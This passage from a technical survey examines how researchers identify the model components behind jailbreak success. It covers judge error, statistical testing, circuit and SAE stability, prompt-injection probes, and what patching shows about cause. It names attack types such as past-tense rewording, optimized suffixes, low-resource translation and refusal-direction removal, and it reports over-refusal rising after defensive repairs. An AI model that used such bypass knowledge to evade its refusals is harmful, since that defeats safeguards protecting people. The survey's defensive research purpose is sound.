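| Phi-3.5-mini | 216 (36%) | 41 | 95 of 380 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 (8%) | 3 | 223 of 546 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 18 (3%) | 2 | 254 of 578 |

The same responses have an attack success rate of 3% or 53%, depending on the judge. Gao's judges were three small open models with an untuned prompt, and the responses came from a set built to validate the HarmBench classifier, so a stronger language model would probably do better.

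When Qwen2.5 7B is the judge, 94% of the attacks it labels as successes are real successes, but so are about 41% of those it labels as failures. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* recommends a conservative judge, one that rarely labels a harmless response a success, even if this lowers the measured success rate. That is reasonable when the aim is to avoid exaggerating an attack, but in a comparison of components, the successes that the judge misses contaminate the failure group.

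If the errors have nothing to do with the component beyond its link to the true outcome, their effect is easy to calculate. Let $q_S$ be the share of labelled successes that are real, and $q_F$ the share of labelled failures that are real. Then

$$\Delta_{\text{measured}} = (q_S + q_F - 1)\,\Delta_{\text{true}}$$

For the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test, $q_S$ is 0.835 and $q_F$ is about 0.975, so 81% of the true contrast remains. For Qwen2.5 7B, about 53% remains. Every component's contrast shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of components should stay the same on average, but weak components become harder to tell from noise.

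Labelling errors do more damage when they depend on the content of the attack. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked a combination of three automated judges against 600 human labels. The combination agreed with the human labels on 89.0% of the examples, but it missed 33% of the real successes in biology and 11.4% in cybersecurity.

Suppose biology and cybersecurity each have 100 real successes and 100 real failures, but the judge mislabels 33 of the biology successes and 11 of the cybersecurity successes as failures. Biology would then make up 43% of the labelled successes and 55% of the labelled failures. A feature that is 1 for biology and 0 for cybersecurity would have a contrast of −0.12 and look like a feature that attacks suppress, even though the attacks work equally well in both subjects.

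The choice of judge also affects which attacks are most common among the successes. Nguyen and colleagues tried eight attacks on three models, with 50 requests each, for 1,200 cases in total. A fine-tuned classifier found 240 successes, of which 39% came from translation into rare languages, 4% from persuasive rewriting and none from nested stories. Their language-model judge found 322 successes, of which 1% came from translation, 25% from persuasive rewriting and 17% from nested stories. Components that merely respond to an attack's style would therefore rank very differently under the two judges.

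### When successes are rare or attempts are many

A small error rate becomes serious when few attacks succeed. Nguyen and colleagues write the share of responses that a judge labels as successes as

$$P(J=1) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly passes. Suppose 100 of 10,000 attacks really succeed, and the judge catches 97 of them but also passes 1% of the failures. That adds 99 false successes, so half of the success group is wrong. A study that keeps only 2 or 3% of its attacks needs a judge with very few false positives, or a person to check the survivors.

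Repeated attempts have a similar effect when one labelled success is enough to count the request as a success. If the judge independently mislabels 1% of failed responses as successes, it will wrongly count about 18% of requests as successes when all 20 attempts at each one failed. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that this figure rises to 39.5% with 50 attempts. Park and colleagues allowed 20 rewordings per request, so requiring a perfect score was probably a sensible precaution, despite its effect on the failure group.

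A request labelled "refused" can also succeed when it is sent again. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 100 times each. Half of the requests succeeded at least once according to the language-model judge, and about 42% did according to an informal manual check. In some pairs of a refused plain request and a successful attack, the difference in outcome may therefore be partly luck, at least when the model samples its replies. Kumar and Ahuja avoided this by having the model always choose its most likely next token.

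### Testing thousands of components

A statistical test at the 5% level flags about one in 20 of the components that have no real connection with success. That would be about 51 false positives among the 1,024 heads of Llama 3 8B, and about 6,250 among the roughly 125,000 SAE features that LOCA considers at a single layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. The p-value must then be below about 0.00005 for a head and 0.0000004 for a feature. On a bell curve, the difference must be about four standard errors for a head and five for a feature, instead of two. This keeps the chance of even one false positive below 5%, but it can miss many weaker components that matter.

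The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the selected components. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q$$

and selects the first $k$ components. With 1,024 heads and $q = 0.05$, it would select 40 heads if the 40th smallest p-value were below 0.00195 and no later one met its own limit. On average, no more than about two of the 40 should be false.

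Either correction works only if the p-values are right, and they can be wrong when prompts share a template, which is common among attack prompts. Suppose 200 successful prompts come from ten templates, 20 from each, and a head's activations on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.5. The 200 prompts then carry about as much information about the head's average as 19 independent ones. A test that treats all 200 as independent will produce far too many small p-values.

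Chance is an unlikely explanation for the 21 suppressed heads that Yin and colleagues found in Llama 3 8B, even though 21 is also about 5% of the 416 heads they analysed. They selected heads by the size of the difference, not by a p-value. Their threshold implies a gap of about 1.35 standard deviations, which is nearly 13 standard errors with 176 pairs. Shared templates would lower that figure, but probably not enough to make chance plausible.

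Their results also show the limits of testing for any difference at all. If they had set the overlap threshold at 0.9 instead of 0.5, 414 of the 416 heads would have counted as either suppressed or persistent. Chance may account for some of these small differences, but adding an attack to a prompt evidently changes nearly every head a little. Correcting for multiple tests doesn't identify which changes matter. A feature that detects role-play, for example, will remain significant after any correction if role-play is more common among the successes.

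The exact list also depends on how the researcher estimates the overlap. Yin and colleagues smoothed each distribution before comparing them, then varied the amount of smoothing. When they used 20% more or less than the standard amount, the lists of suppressed and persistent heads had a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.8 with the originals. With 60% less, the similarity for Llama 3's suppressed heads fell to 0.55. The overall ranking of heads changed much less, so the heads near the threshold are the least certain members of the list.

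### Finding and testing components on the same examples

Suppose none of 1,024 heads really differs between successful and failed attacks, and a researcher compares 200 of each. Each head's measured contrast still varies by chance, with a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations. If the heads vary independently, the ten with the highest contrasts will average about 0.27 standard deviations, only because the researcher picked the highest. On new prompts, the same ten heads will average about zero.

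Heads with a real effect are subject to a milder version of this problem. A head is more likely to reach the top of the list when chance has exaggerated its contrast, so the measured effects of the selected heads are too large on average. Researchers usually address this with held-out evaluation, choosing the components on one set of examples and measuring their effect on another.

Kirch and colleagues' attacks reuse the same requests and prompt formats many times, so a random split would put nearly every request and format in both the training and test sets. A probe could then do well on the test set by remembering which requests are easy and which formats are strong. Keeping whole requests and whole formats out of the training set gives a harder and more informative test. Kumar and Ahuja split their attacks at random, but this matters little for LOCA because it learns nothing from the other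 examples.

Park and colleagues used the same 100 requests to find the heads, train their multipliers, and measure the result. In one control, they trained multipliers for ten random heads that had appeared in neither the success nor the failure circuits, and the ASR in Llama fell from 42% to 25%. With the 11 selected heads, it fell to 13%. Training on those requests therefore produced more than half of the 29-point reduction even without the right heads. Over-refusal also rose more with the selected heads, to 66.2% compared with 43.3% for the random heads.

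Repairing Llama also lowered the ASR of two attacks not used in its training, from 15% to 1% for optimized suffixes and from 30% to 15% for LogiBreak, which rewrites requests as formal logic. The model is therefore unlikely to have only memorized the 100 requests. But it also refused about two thirds of the harmless requests in the over-refusal test, so it may have resisted the new attacks because it refuses more of everything. A direct test of the 11 heads would be to zero them in the original model and use past-tense versions of requests that were not used to select the heads.

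## Do the same components appear across attacks, models and repeated runs?

A set of components can pass a test on new requests and still matter only for the attack researchers used to find it. The set can also depend on the model, the language of the request, or chance in the search.

### Predicting the success of an unfamiliar attack

Kirch and colleagues tested whether probes trained on some attacks would work on others. Their probes, which averaged the last prompt token's activations over all layers, were 70% to over 80% accurate when the training data included all 35 attack methods. The researchers then left each of the ten most successful attacks out of the training data in turn. On the omitted attack, mean accuracy was typically under 70% and often below chance, and only a few probes exceeded 80%.

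Mistral's model was the exception, with consistently better predictions. It had no explicit safety training, and the median attack method succeeded on it 26% of the time, compared with 2–10% on the other four models. Attacks may not need to do anything very specific to get past such weak refusals. The Mistral probes were also trained on far more successes. On Llama 3.2 3B, the best attack method succeeded on only 14% of the requests, or about 42 attempts.

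Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. But a probe's accuracy on unfamiliar attacks can exaggerate the difference, because accuracy depends on the threshold for predicting success. Suppose a probe predicts success when its score is above 0.5, and on an unfamiliar attack the successes score 0.4 and the failures 0.2. The probe predicts that every attempt will fail, so if 70% succeeded, its accuracy is 30%. Its AUROC, which is the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, is 1 because every success still scores higher than every failure.

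Poor transfer could also mean that the probes had relied on the attacks' styles, which would be useless for an attack method that wasn't in their training data. Kirch and colleagues use "universal" only for features simple enough for current probes to find, and they accept that attacks may share features their probes can't detect.

They also used the probes to change the models' behaviour on 100 plain harmful requests. They shifted every token's activation by a fixed amount along one direction when using a linear probe. For a non-linear probe (a small neural network), they adjusted the activations step by step until the probe's prediction reached a target. They kept only settings that left MMLU scores almost unchanged. The non-linear probes had larger effects, both toward attack success and toward refusal. Pushing toward success nearly doubled the attack success rate, and pushing toward refusal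 worked better than a simple round of safety fine-tuning.

Kirch and colleagues take this as evidence that models encode the features behind success non-linearly. But the non-linear intervention also adapted its push to each prompt, while the linear one did not. A linear probe with its own target would have been a fairer comparison.

The probes' failure to transfer may be consistent with Ball and colleagues' finding that a vector from one type of attack can stop very different types. A probe has to distinguish successes from failures within an unfamiliar attack, while a vector only has to push the model toward refusal.

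### Three lists of heads and one repair

Park and colleagues searched for attention heads behind three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B. In the table, L0H3 means head 3 in layer 0, the first layer.

| Attack | Heads found |
|---|---|
| Past tense | L0H3, L7H14, L10H19, L10H25, L13H8, L13H18, L13H25, L13H30, L14H14, L16H30, L19H11 |
| Optimized suffix | L0H3, L1H24, L30H1, L31H5 |
| Logical rewording (LogiBreak) | L24H27, L28H13 |

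The Jaccard similarity, or Jaccard index, used earlier for experts, also works for these lists. For two lists $A$ and $B$, it is

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The past-tense and suffix lists share one head and contain 11 + 4 − 1 = 14 different heads, so their index is 1/14, or 0.07. Because the lists differ so much in length, their index would be only 4/11, or 0.36, even if all four suffix heads were also past-tense heads. The logical-rewording list shares no heads with either, so both of its indices are zero. Two random lists of 11 and 4 heads, out of the model's 1,024, would share at least one head about 4% of the time, so the small overlap between the past-tense and suffix lists is probably not a coincidence.

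That head, L0H3, is also the only one of the 11 that remained on the success-only list after the past-tense repair. It distinguished past from present tense poorly, and Park and colleagues suggest it has a more basic role, perhaps in starting a refusal. Because L0H3 is in the first layer, it receives tokens before any other part of the model has processed them, so it can't respond to harm that depends on context. It may respond to particular words or to the chat template.

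As the previous section described, the repair that Park and colleagues trained on past-tense prompts also worked on the other two attacks, even though the three have little in common judging by the lists. It reduced success rates to 1% for suffixes and 15% for logical rewording. Repairs they apparently built from each attack's own heads did hardly better, at 1% and 13%. These repairs also caused slightly less over-refusal (59.5% and 64.9%, compared with 66.8% for the past-tense repair).

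The repair can transfer across attacks even if they use different heads, because it also changes other parts of the model. Its last stage fine-tunes the model's weights on refusals, which can strengthen any later step in refusal that all three attacks have to get past, even if they reach it through separate heads. When Park and colleagues ran the whole procedure on ten random heads, the past-tense success rate fell even further, to 5%, but over-refusal rose to 89%. The choice of heads seems to affect how selectively the model learns to refuse more than whether it learns to refuse the attack.

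Results from *AttentionSwitch* (2026) support this explanation. Its defence learns which heads to rescale and by how much. On average, a version trained only on plain harmful requests rejected 96.4% of attacks, one trained on handwritten jailbreaks rejected 98.3%, and one trained on optimized suffixes rejected 97.2%. A version trained on all three kinds of prompt rejected 96.6%. Over-refusal was between 10% and 12% in every version. Plain requests contain no attack, so the first version must have rejected attacks without learning how they work. A defence can evidently transfer by strengthening the response to harmful requests in general.

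Researchers could test the heads directly, without changing the weights, by zeroing the heads on each of the three lists in turn in the original model and running all three attacks each time. If zeroing the past-tense heads also weakened the suffix attack, those heads would matter for both attacks, even though they appear on only one list. Park and colleagues report the effect of zeroing heads only for the past-tense attack.

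### How much a circuit changes between runs

The lists might also differ because the search is noisy. Park and colleagues used EAP-IG, which scores every connection in the model by its estimated effect and keeps the strongest as the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* tested how repeatable EAP-IG's results are on three simple language tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The study drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, so that some prompts appeared several times and others not at all, and rebuilt the circuit for each dataset.

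The average Jaccard index between these circuits was 0.56, at which two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. The Llama circuits were less stable than those in GPT-2. Changing the method's settings mattered more, and one variant's circuit in the Llama chat model had an index of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit. The paper tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

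Much of the instability comes from real differences between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection, measured by patching it, had a standard deviation of about half its mean. Estimates from a single gradient varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* traces part of the noise to how EAP-IG handles the path between its two prompts. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by the average gradient along the path, which is accurate only if the activation changes at a steady rate. Suppose the path has two steps. The activation rises by 0.9 in the first, where the gradient is 0, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is −8. EAP-IG multiplies a total change of 1 by an average gradient of −4 and gets −4. The true effect is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−8), or −0.8. The paper's own method, CEAP, does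 the second calculation:

$$\sum_{k} \frac{\partial M(x^k)}{\partial a}\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^{k}\big)$$

Here $M$ is the measure of the model's behaviour, and $x^k$ and $a^k$ are the input and activation at step $k$. Circuits from CEAP were at least as repeatable as those from EAP-IG, and often more so.

A better estimate doesn't remove the effect of wording. On a task where GPT-2 small matches a verb to its subject, the prompt templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but almost not at all between groups. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports a much higher index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts, but it left this task out of that test and compared circuits averaged over many prompts. The two attacks, a past-tense question and a request in formal logic, differ far more than two templates for a grammar exercise, so it is unsurprising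 that their circuits differ.

Circuits that look different may still work the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five small models for a task that required copying a token from earlier in the prompt. The tokens came from groups that were common or rare in the training data. Circuits for the different groups looked specialized, yet connections found for one group also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections that most groups shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

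Repeated searches within the same group also gave different circuits. Makou and colleagues think such a search picks one of many interchangeable circuits, and that researchers should test each circuit on every condition before concluding that mechanisms differ. As a check, they trained small models to use different components for two rules, and their tests detected the difference. Their findings may not apply to refusal, because copying is much simpler and their largest model had 1.4 billion parameters. Still, their result is a good reason not to infer three separate mechanisms from Park and colleagues' three lists.

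Park and colleagues' method may be especially sensitive to noise because it subtracts one set of circuits from another. Suppose 50 heads belong to both the success and the failure circuits, and the search has an 80% chance of finding each head in either set. If the errors are independent, each head has a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of being found only in the success circuits, so about eight heads would wrongly appear specific to successful attacks. Park and colleagues repeated the search with five wordings of the refusal, but this doesn't show how the lists would change with different requests. Lai and colleagues' rule of keeping only experts selected in every random sample is one way to screen out such errors.

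### SAE features and the random seed

The dictionary of SAE features can change between training runs because training starts from random weights, which are set by a seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed. Just 30% of the features were shared across seeds for a dictionary of about 131,000 features on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. TopK autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features, depended on the seed more than an older type did.

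Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if the cosine similarity between its direction and that of some feature in that run was at least 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, which may be because the model and dictionary were smaller.

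Removing the stable features damaged the autoencoder's reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Unstable features were active less often, and automatic descriptions linked them more often to word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. An oddly formatted attack might easily activate such features, whether or not it succeeds.

But the unstable features weren't simply noise. They tended to occupy the same region of activation space in every run, and each autoencoder divided that region differently. For example, one autoencoder might describe a three-dimensional region with the directions

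$$(1,0,0),\quad (0,1,0),\quad (0,0,1)$$

and another might use

$$\tfrac13(2,2,-1),\quad \tfrac13(2,-1,2),\quad \tfrac13(-1,2,2)$$

The highest cosine similarity between features in the two sets is 0.67, so none of them would count as a match. But either set can describe any vector in the region, and removing all three features of either set removes the same information from the model.

Explanations of single attacks, such as those from Kumar and Ahuja's LOCA, may depend on the autoencoder's random seed. With a different seed, LOCA might still restore refusal with about six changes, but to features with different descriptions. The number of changes could therefore be more reproducible than the explanation involving "Developer Mode" and requests for code. Repeating the search with several autoencoders or checking whether the named features reappear in other runs would test this.

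### Other models and larger ones

Researchers can't compare heads between models by number, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary. Park and colleagues' past-tense lists for Llama and Gemma both include L0H3, but this is a coincidence. Depth is easier to compare, and it differs a good deal across their four lists. Eight of Llama's 11 heads are in layers 10 to 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5 7B, five of the seven are in layers 24 to 26 of 28, and in OLMo 2, six of the ten are in the first two layers.

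Yin and colleagues found a more consistent pattern, with the suppressed heads mostly in the early layers of both Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. But both models belong to the same family, and the researchers say the pattern needs broader testing. Their detector, which reads signals of harm that survive an attack, had average F1 scores between 0.75 and 0.89 on seven Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. Such signals therefore exist in all three families, but the detector's scores don't show whether attacks suppress similar heads in each.

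Component studies have covered open models released in 2025. Kumar and Ahuja applied LOCA to Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 8B, and Marbut and colleagues studied the experts of GPT-OSS 20B. There is less evidence for models with 70 billion parameters or more. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but a direction doesn't identify which components an attack changes.

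Yin and colleagues had to alter about 40 heads in Llama 3 70B, compared with 8 in Llama 3 8B, but the larger model has five times as many heads (5,120), so the share is about 0.8% in both. The 70B result is preliminary, partly because successful attacks on that model were scarce, but if it holds up, refusal isn't more widely distributed in the larger model.

### Requests in other languages

Translating a request changes every word, so it is a demanding test of whether the same parts of a model still control refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) examined 14 languages and found that a refusal direction computed in a language where the model reliably refuses also works in others, and that removing that direction nearly eliminates refusals in all of them.

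Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, extended the test to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5 14B. The model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When a model already answers nearly everything, removing a refusal direction can't raise the rate much, so Ivanova measured the share of the remaining refusals that disappeared:

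$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

Here $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Removing the English direction raised this share in Belarusian from 0.24 to 0.99, so $\Delta$ is 0.75/0.76, or about 0.99. It also eliminated most of the few refusals in Bashkir and Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction worked well in English and Tajik but only weakly in Bashkir.

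The Bashkir and Tajik directions had little or no reliable effect, even in their own languages. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more requests in Bashkir, with $\Delta$ at −1.30. If the model answers nearly all requests, harmful or harmless, the difference between the model's average activations on the two kinds has little to do with refusal.

When Ivanova added the English direction instead of removing it, the share of answered requests fell from 0.88 to 0.41 in Bashkir and from 0.92 to 0.43 in Tajik. The model may have a refusal mechanism that works across languages but is rarely activated by harmful requests in Bashkir or Tajik. Activations for harmful and harmless requests were also much harder to separate in these languages than in English. If so, translating a request could work as an attack without suppressing the refusal signal, because that signal was never strong.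 Ivanova tested one direction in one model, so individual heads or SAE features may still change their role between languages.

### Prompt injection

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material the model is meant to process, such as a web page. The attack succeeds if the model follows that instruction instead of the developer's. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained one probe to detect whether an injection is present and another to predict whether it will succeed. They trained the second probe only on attacks, comparing those that succeeded with those that failed.

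Both probes read the same quantity for each attention head:

$$\rho = \frac{S_{\text{ins}}}{S_{\text{ins}} + S_{\text{data}} + \epsilon}$$

$S_{\text{ins}}$ and $S_{\text{data}}$ are the attention from the last prompt token to the developer's instructions and to the data, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A head with 30% of its attention on the instructions and 10% on the data has a $\rho$ of 0.75. Training pushed most heads' weights to zero. In Qwen3 8B, the presence probe kept about 10 heads for each task, while the success probe usually kept 100 to 300 of the model's 1,152.

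The two sets of weights were nearly orthogonal, and Qin and colleagues conclude that noticing an injection and obeying it are distinct internal processes. The difference in the number of heads is better evidence for this than the orthogonality, because random sets of 10 and 200 heads would share fewer than two on average, so their weights would also be nearly orthogonal. The training penalty also tends to drop heads that repeat information the probe already gets from other heads, which can make two sets of heads look more different than the mechanisms are.

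After training on any one of six types of injection, the presence probe separated injected from clean prompts for all six, with an AUROC of 1 in each of four settings. The attacks therefore have a detectable feature in common, but it appears whether or not they succeed. On one task, with the weakest developer instructions, 322 of 500 attacks on Qwen3 8B failed, and the probe flagged all 322.

Even a shared trace can come partly from the surrounding text. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) compares attacks with matched conversations that contain no injection. Across six models, the median AUROC of standard probes fell from 0.99 in the usual test to 0.87 against the matched conversations, even in applications that the training data had covered. When the training data included matched clean examples, the median against the matched conversations rose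 to 0.98.

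## What interventions can show about cause

Most of these studies also change a component and check whether the model's answer changes. They then often call the component causal. "Causal" can mean four different things, and each needs its own experiment. In this table, the behaviour to explain is an attack's success.

| Claim | Experiment | Supporting result |
|---|---|---|
| Production: changing the component can make the model answer | Change the component on a prompt that the model refuses | The model answers |
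| Need: the attack can't succeed without the component | Remove the component during a successful attack | The model refuses |
| Mediation: real attacks work through the component | During a successful attack, return the component to its value in a refused prompt | The model refuses |
| Specificity: the effect belongs to this component | Change other components equally strongly, and make the original change on harmless prompts | Much smaller effects |

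It is usually easiest to show that changing certain components can make a model comply with harmful requests. Yin and colleagues did this in Llama 3 8B by shifting the activations of eight attention heads away from refusal, with no attack in the prompt. But a real attack might not shift those activations as far, or might succeed even if they stayed the same.

A model component can be necessary for an attack without mediating it. Suppose a model can't write fluent English without a certain head. Zeroing the head would stop every attack, but it would also ruin every harmless answer. The head mediates an attack only if the attack changes the head's activation and that change helps produce the answer. A test of mediation therefore replaces the head's activation with its value from a refused prompt instead of with zero.

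Some researchers also use "causal" for a statistic that involves no intervention. Zhao, Li and Sun (2025), in *SoK*, define a neuron's causal effect on a prompt $x$ as the change in a judge's verdict when they set the neuron to zero:

$$\text{ACE}_n = \big|\,\text{judge}(x) - \text{judge}(x \mid do(n = 0))\,\big|$$

If $x$ is a successful attack, zeroing a neuron tests whether the attack needs that neuron. Testing every neuron this way would take too long, so they propose ranking neurons by their weights in a logistic regression that predicts the verdict from the activations. Those weights only measure correlation, so they can suggest which neurons to test but can't support any of the four claims.

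### Two directions of patching

Researchers can patch activations between a successful and a failed attack in either direction. Copying a component's activation from the success into the failure tests whether that change alone makes the model answer. Copying the failure's activation into the success tests whether the attack needs the activation being replaced.

Whether a patching experiment tests sufficiency or necessity depends on whether the behaviour to explain is refusal or the attack's success. Kumar and Ahuja copied activations from a refused request into a successful attack. Their experiment shows which activations are sufficient to restore refusal, and also which changes were necessary for the attack to succeed. They didn't copy activations from the attack into the refused request.

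The two directions can give very different results. Suppose a score measures how strongly the model favours answering, and a researcher takes one component's activation from one prompt and everything else from the other.

| Component from | Rest of the model from the failure | Rest of the model from the success |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0 | 2 |
| Success | 1 | 6 |

Patching a component's activation from a successful attack into a failed one raises the score from 0 to 1, while patching in the other direction lowers it from 6 to 2. The component therefore looks minor in the first test and important in the second. Both measurements are correct, because the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is also in the state that a successful attack produces.

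Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, call the gap between the two measurements an interaction. If $Y_{rc}$ is the score with the rest of the model from prompt $r$ and the component from prompt $c$, then

$$\text{INT} = Y_{SS} - Y_{SF} - Y_{FS} + Y_{FF}$$

which is 6 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 3 in the example. They prove an upper limit on its size:

$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert\,\lVert\delta_B\rVert\,\max\lVert\nabla^2 Y\rVert$$

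Here $\delta_M$ is the difference in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses the component, and the last term measures the curvature of the later layers' response. The limit is small when the prompts are nearly alike and zero when the later layers respond linearly.

Their measurements fit this. They ranked all the attention heads in GPT-2 small by each direction of patching and compared the rankings. On a task where the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On a task where the model has to name the person who receives something, the correlation was 0.919 when the second prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it used new names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names was 0.15.

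This matters for the choice of jailbreak pairs. A past-tense request and its present-tense version differ by only a few words, so the two directions should mostly agree. A plain request and a three-hundred-word role-play prompt differ much more, so a ranking of components from one direction may be a poor guide to the ranking from the other.

Each direction can miss components that the other reveals, so neither is the correct one. The effects of components also don't reliably add up. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated the 26 heads of a known circuit in GPT-2 small, the model's preference for the right name fell by about 4.7, but it fell by only 3.68 when they ablated all 144 heads.

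A component's depth also affects what a patch can show. *How to use and interpret activation patching* points out that a component in a late layer receives the results of all earlier layers. Copying its activation from a successful attack may therefore copy a decision to answer that was computed earlier. The patch would then work even if the attack had acted twenty layers before that component.

### Does a measured effect carry over?

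An attack changes many components at once, but most experiments patch one at a time. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show what this can miss. Let $a$ be the activation of an early component and $b$ that of a later one, both zero on the original prompt, and suppose the later one simply copies the earlier one. Patching the early component gives states where $b = a$. Patching the later one gives states where $a = 0$. The term

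$$a\,(b - a)$$

is zero in all of those states, so a model could contain any amount of this interaction without affecting either experiment. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, however, the term is −1. An attack could easily produce such a state, since its wording can reach the later component by other routes.

Patching one site at a time leaves more untested as the number of sites grows. For linear connections, Kadu and colleagues calculate that it leaves untested 30% of the dimensions of a broad class of possible mechanisms with two sites, and 71.4% with five.

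Kadu and colleagues also propose a direct test. The researcher changes the early component and runs the model twice, once with the later component held at its original output and once with a replacement output. The difference between the two runs is the later component's effect after the change. In GPT-2 small, on the task with names, changing one head altered a later head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. A later component's measured effect can evidently stay nearly the same when an earlier one changes, although Kadu and colleagues call this result exploratory, and the task is far simpler than refusal.

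### Activations that the model never produces

An intervention is also hard to interpret if it creates a state that no prompt would. Setting an activation to zero can do this because, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* notes, zero has no special meaning for most components. Replacing the activation with its average over many prompts is only slightly better. Adding a large vector or multiplying an activation can move the model even further from its normal states. Swain and Dutta, for example, multiplied some features by eight. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found tentative evidence that some ways of corrupting a prompt make a model behave abnormally, and suggested that this may make the resulting claims unreliable.

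Even copying a natural value can create an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which all natural activations lie within a circle of radius 1. Two of them are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle, about 1.41 from its centre.

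Kumar and Ahuja's LOCA makes this kind of patch because it changes an activation along only one SAE direction. They chose patching over adding vectors partly because they expected patched activations to stay within the normal range, but the geometry doesn't guarantee that.

An intervention that moves an activation outside its normal range may do no harm if the next layer's output doesn't depend on the direction of the move. Grant and colleagues worry more about "hidden pathways", parts of the network that natural inputs never activate but an intervention can. The model may then give the expected answer for a reason unrelated to its usual behaviour.

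Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, built such pathways to see whether anyone could detect them. They added units to four language models and set each unit's threshold just above the highest value that any test prompt produced. For example, if the highest value was 5 and the threshold was 5.2, the unit stayed inactive on every test prompt but activated when an intervention pushed the value to 7.

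The distance between a patched activation and its nearest natural neighbour didn't distinguish successful interventions that had used the planted units from those that hadn't. On a task with gendered pronouns, its AUROC was 0.21 to 0.46, so the interventions that had used the planted units tended to be closer to natural activations. A better test limited every later neuron to the range it shows in natural runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This test worked well when individual neurons left their normal range, but was much less reliable when only their combination was unnatural.

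Trained interventions were especially likely to use the planted units. On the pronoun task, when these units pushed individual neurons outside their normal range, 81–100% of one trained method's successes depended mainly on the planted units. Hidden pathways seem rarer in unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successes relied on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5 7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task relied on such neurons, but only for a search that had to avoid the main direction the model uses.

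Liu and Chen's test would suit Yin and colleagues' experiment, although Liu and Chen didn't study refusal. A researcher could repeat the push on the eight heads while keeping later neurons within their range during real attacks. If the model still answered, the push would be better evidence about how attacks work.

### Training multipliers on random heads

Training can also make a poorly chosen component look important. As a control, Park and colleagues trained multipliers on ten random heads, all outside the success and failure circuits, which gives a rough idea of how large this effect is. The table also includes their two versions of ordinary fine-tuning, which target no particular heads.

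| Version of Llama | ASR | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 28.9% | 68.2 |
| Multipliers on ten random heads | 25% | 43.3% | 67.4 |
| Multipliers on the 11 selected heads | 13% | 66.2% | 64.3 |
| Fine-tuning with 5% refusals | 21% | 50.8% | 67.8 |
| Fine-tuning with 30% refusals | 3% | 80.3% | 67.7 |

Training multipliers on the selected heads lowered the attack success rate by 29 points. Training them on random heads lowered it by 17, so the choice of heads accounts for 12 points. When Park and colleagues zeroed heads instead, the selected heads lowered the rate by 13 points and random heads by only 1 or 2. Zeroing can only remove what a head contributes, whereas multipliers on ten heads with 128 channels each have 1,280 adjustable values, and training can apparently set these so that even unrelated heads favour refusal.

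The remaining 12 points may not be due to location alone. Over-refusal also rose more with the selected heads, and a model that refuses more of everything will refuse more attacks. Linear interpolation between the two fine-tuning results gives an over-refusal rate of about 64% at an ASR of 13%, close to the 66.2% for the selected heads. So at this stage of the repair, choosing the heads made the model no more selective in what it refused than fine-tuning without selecting heads.

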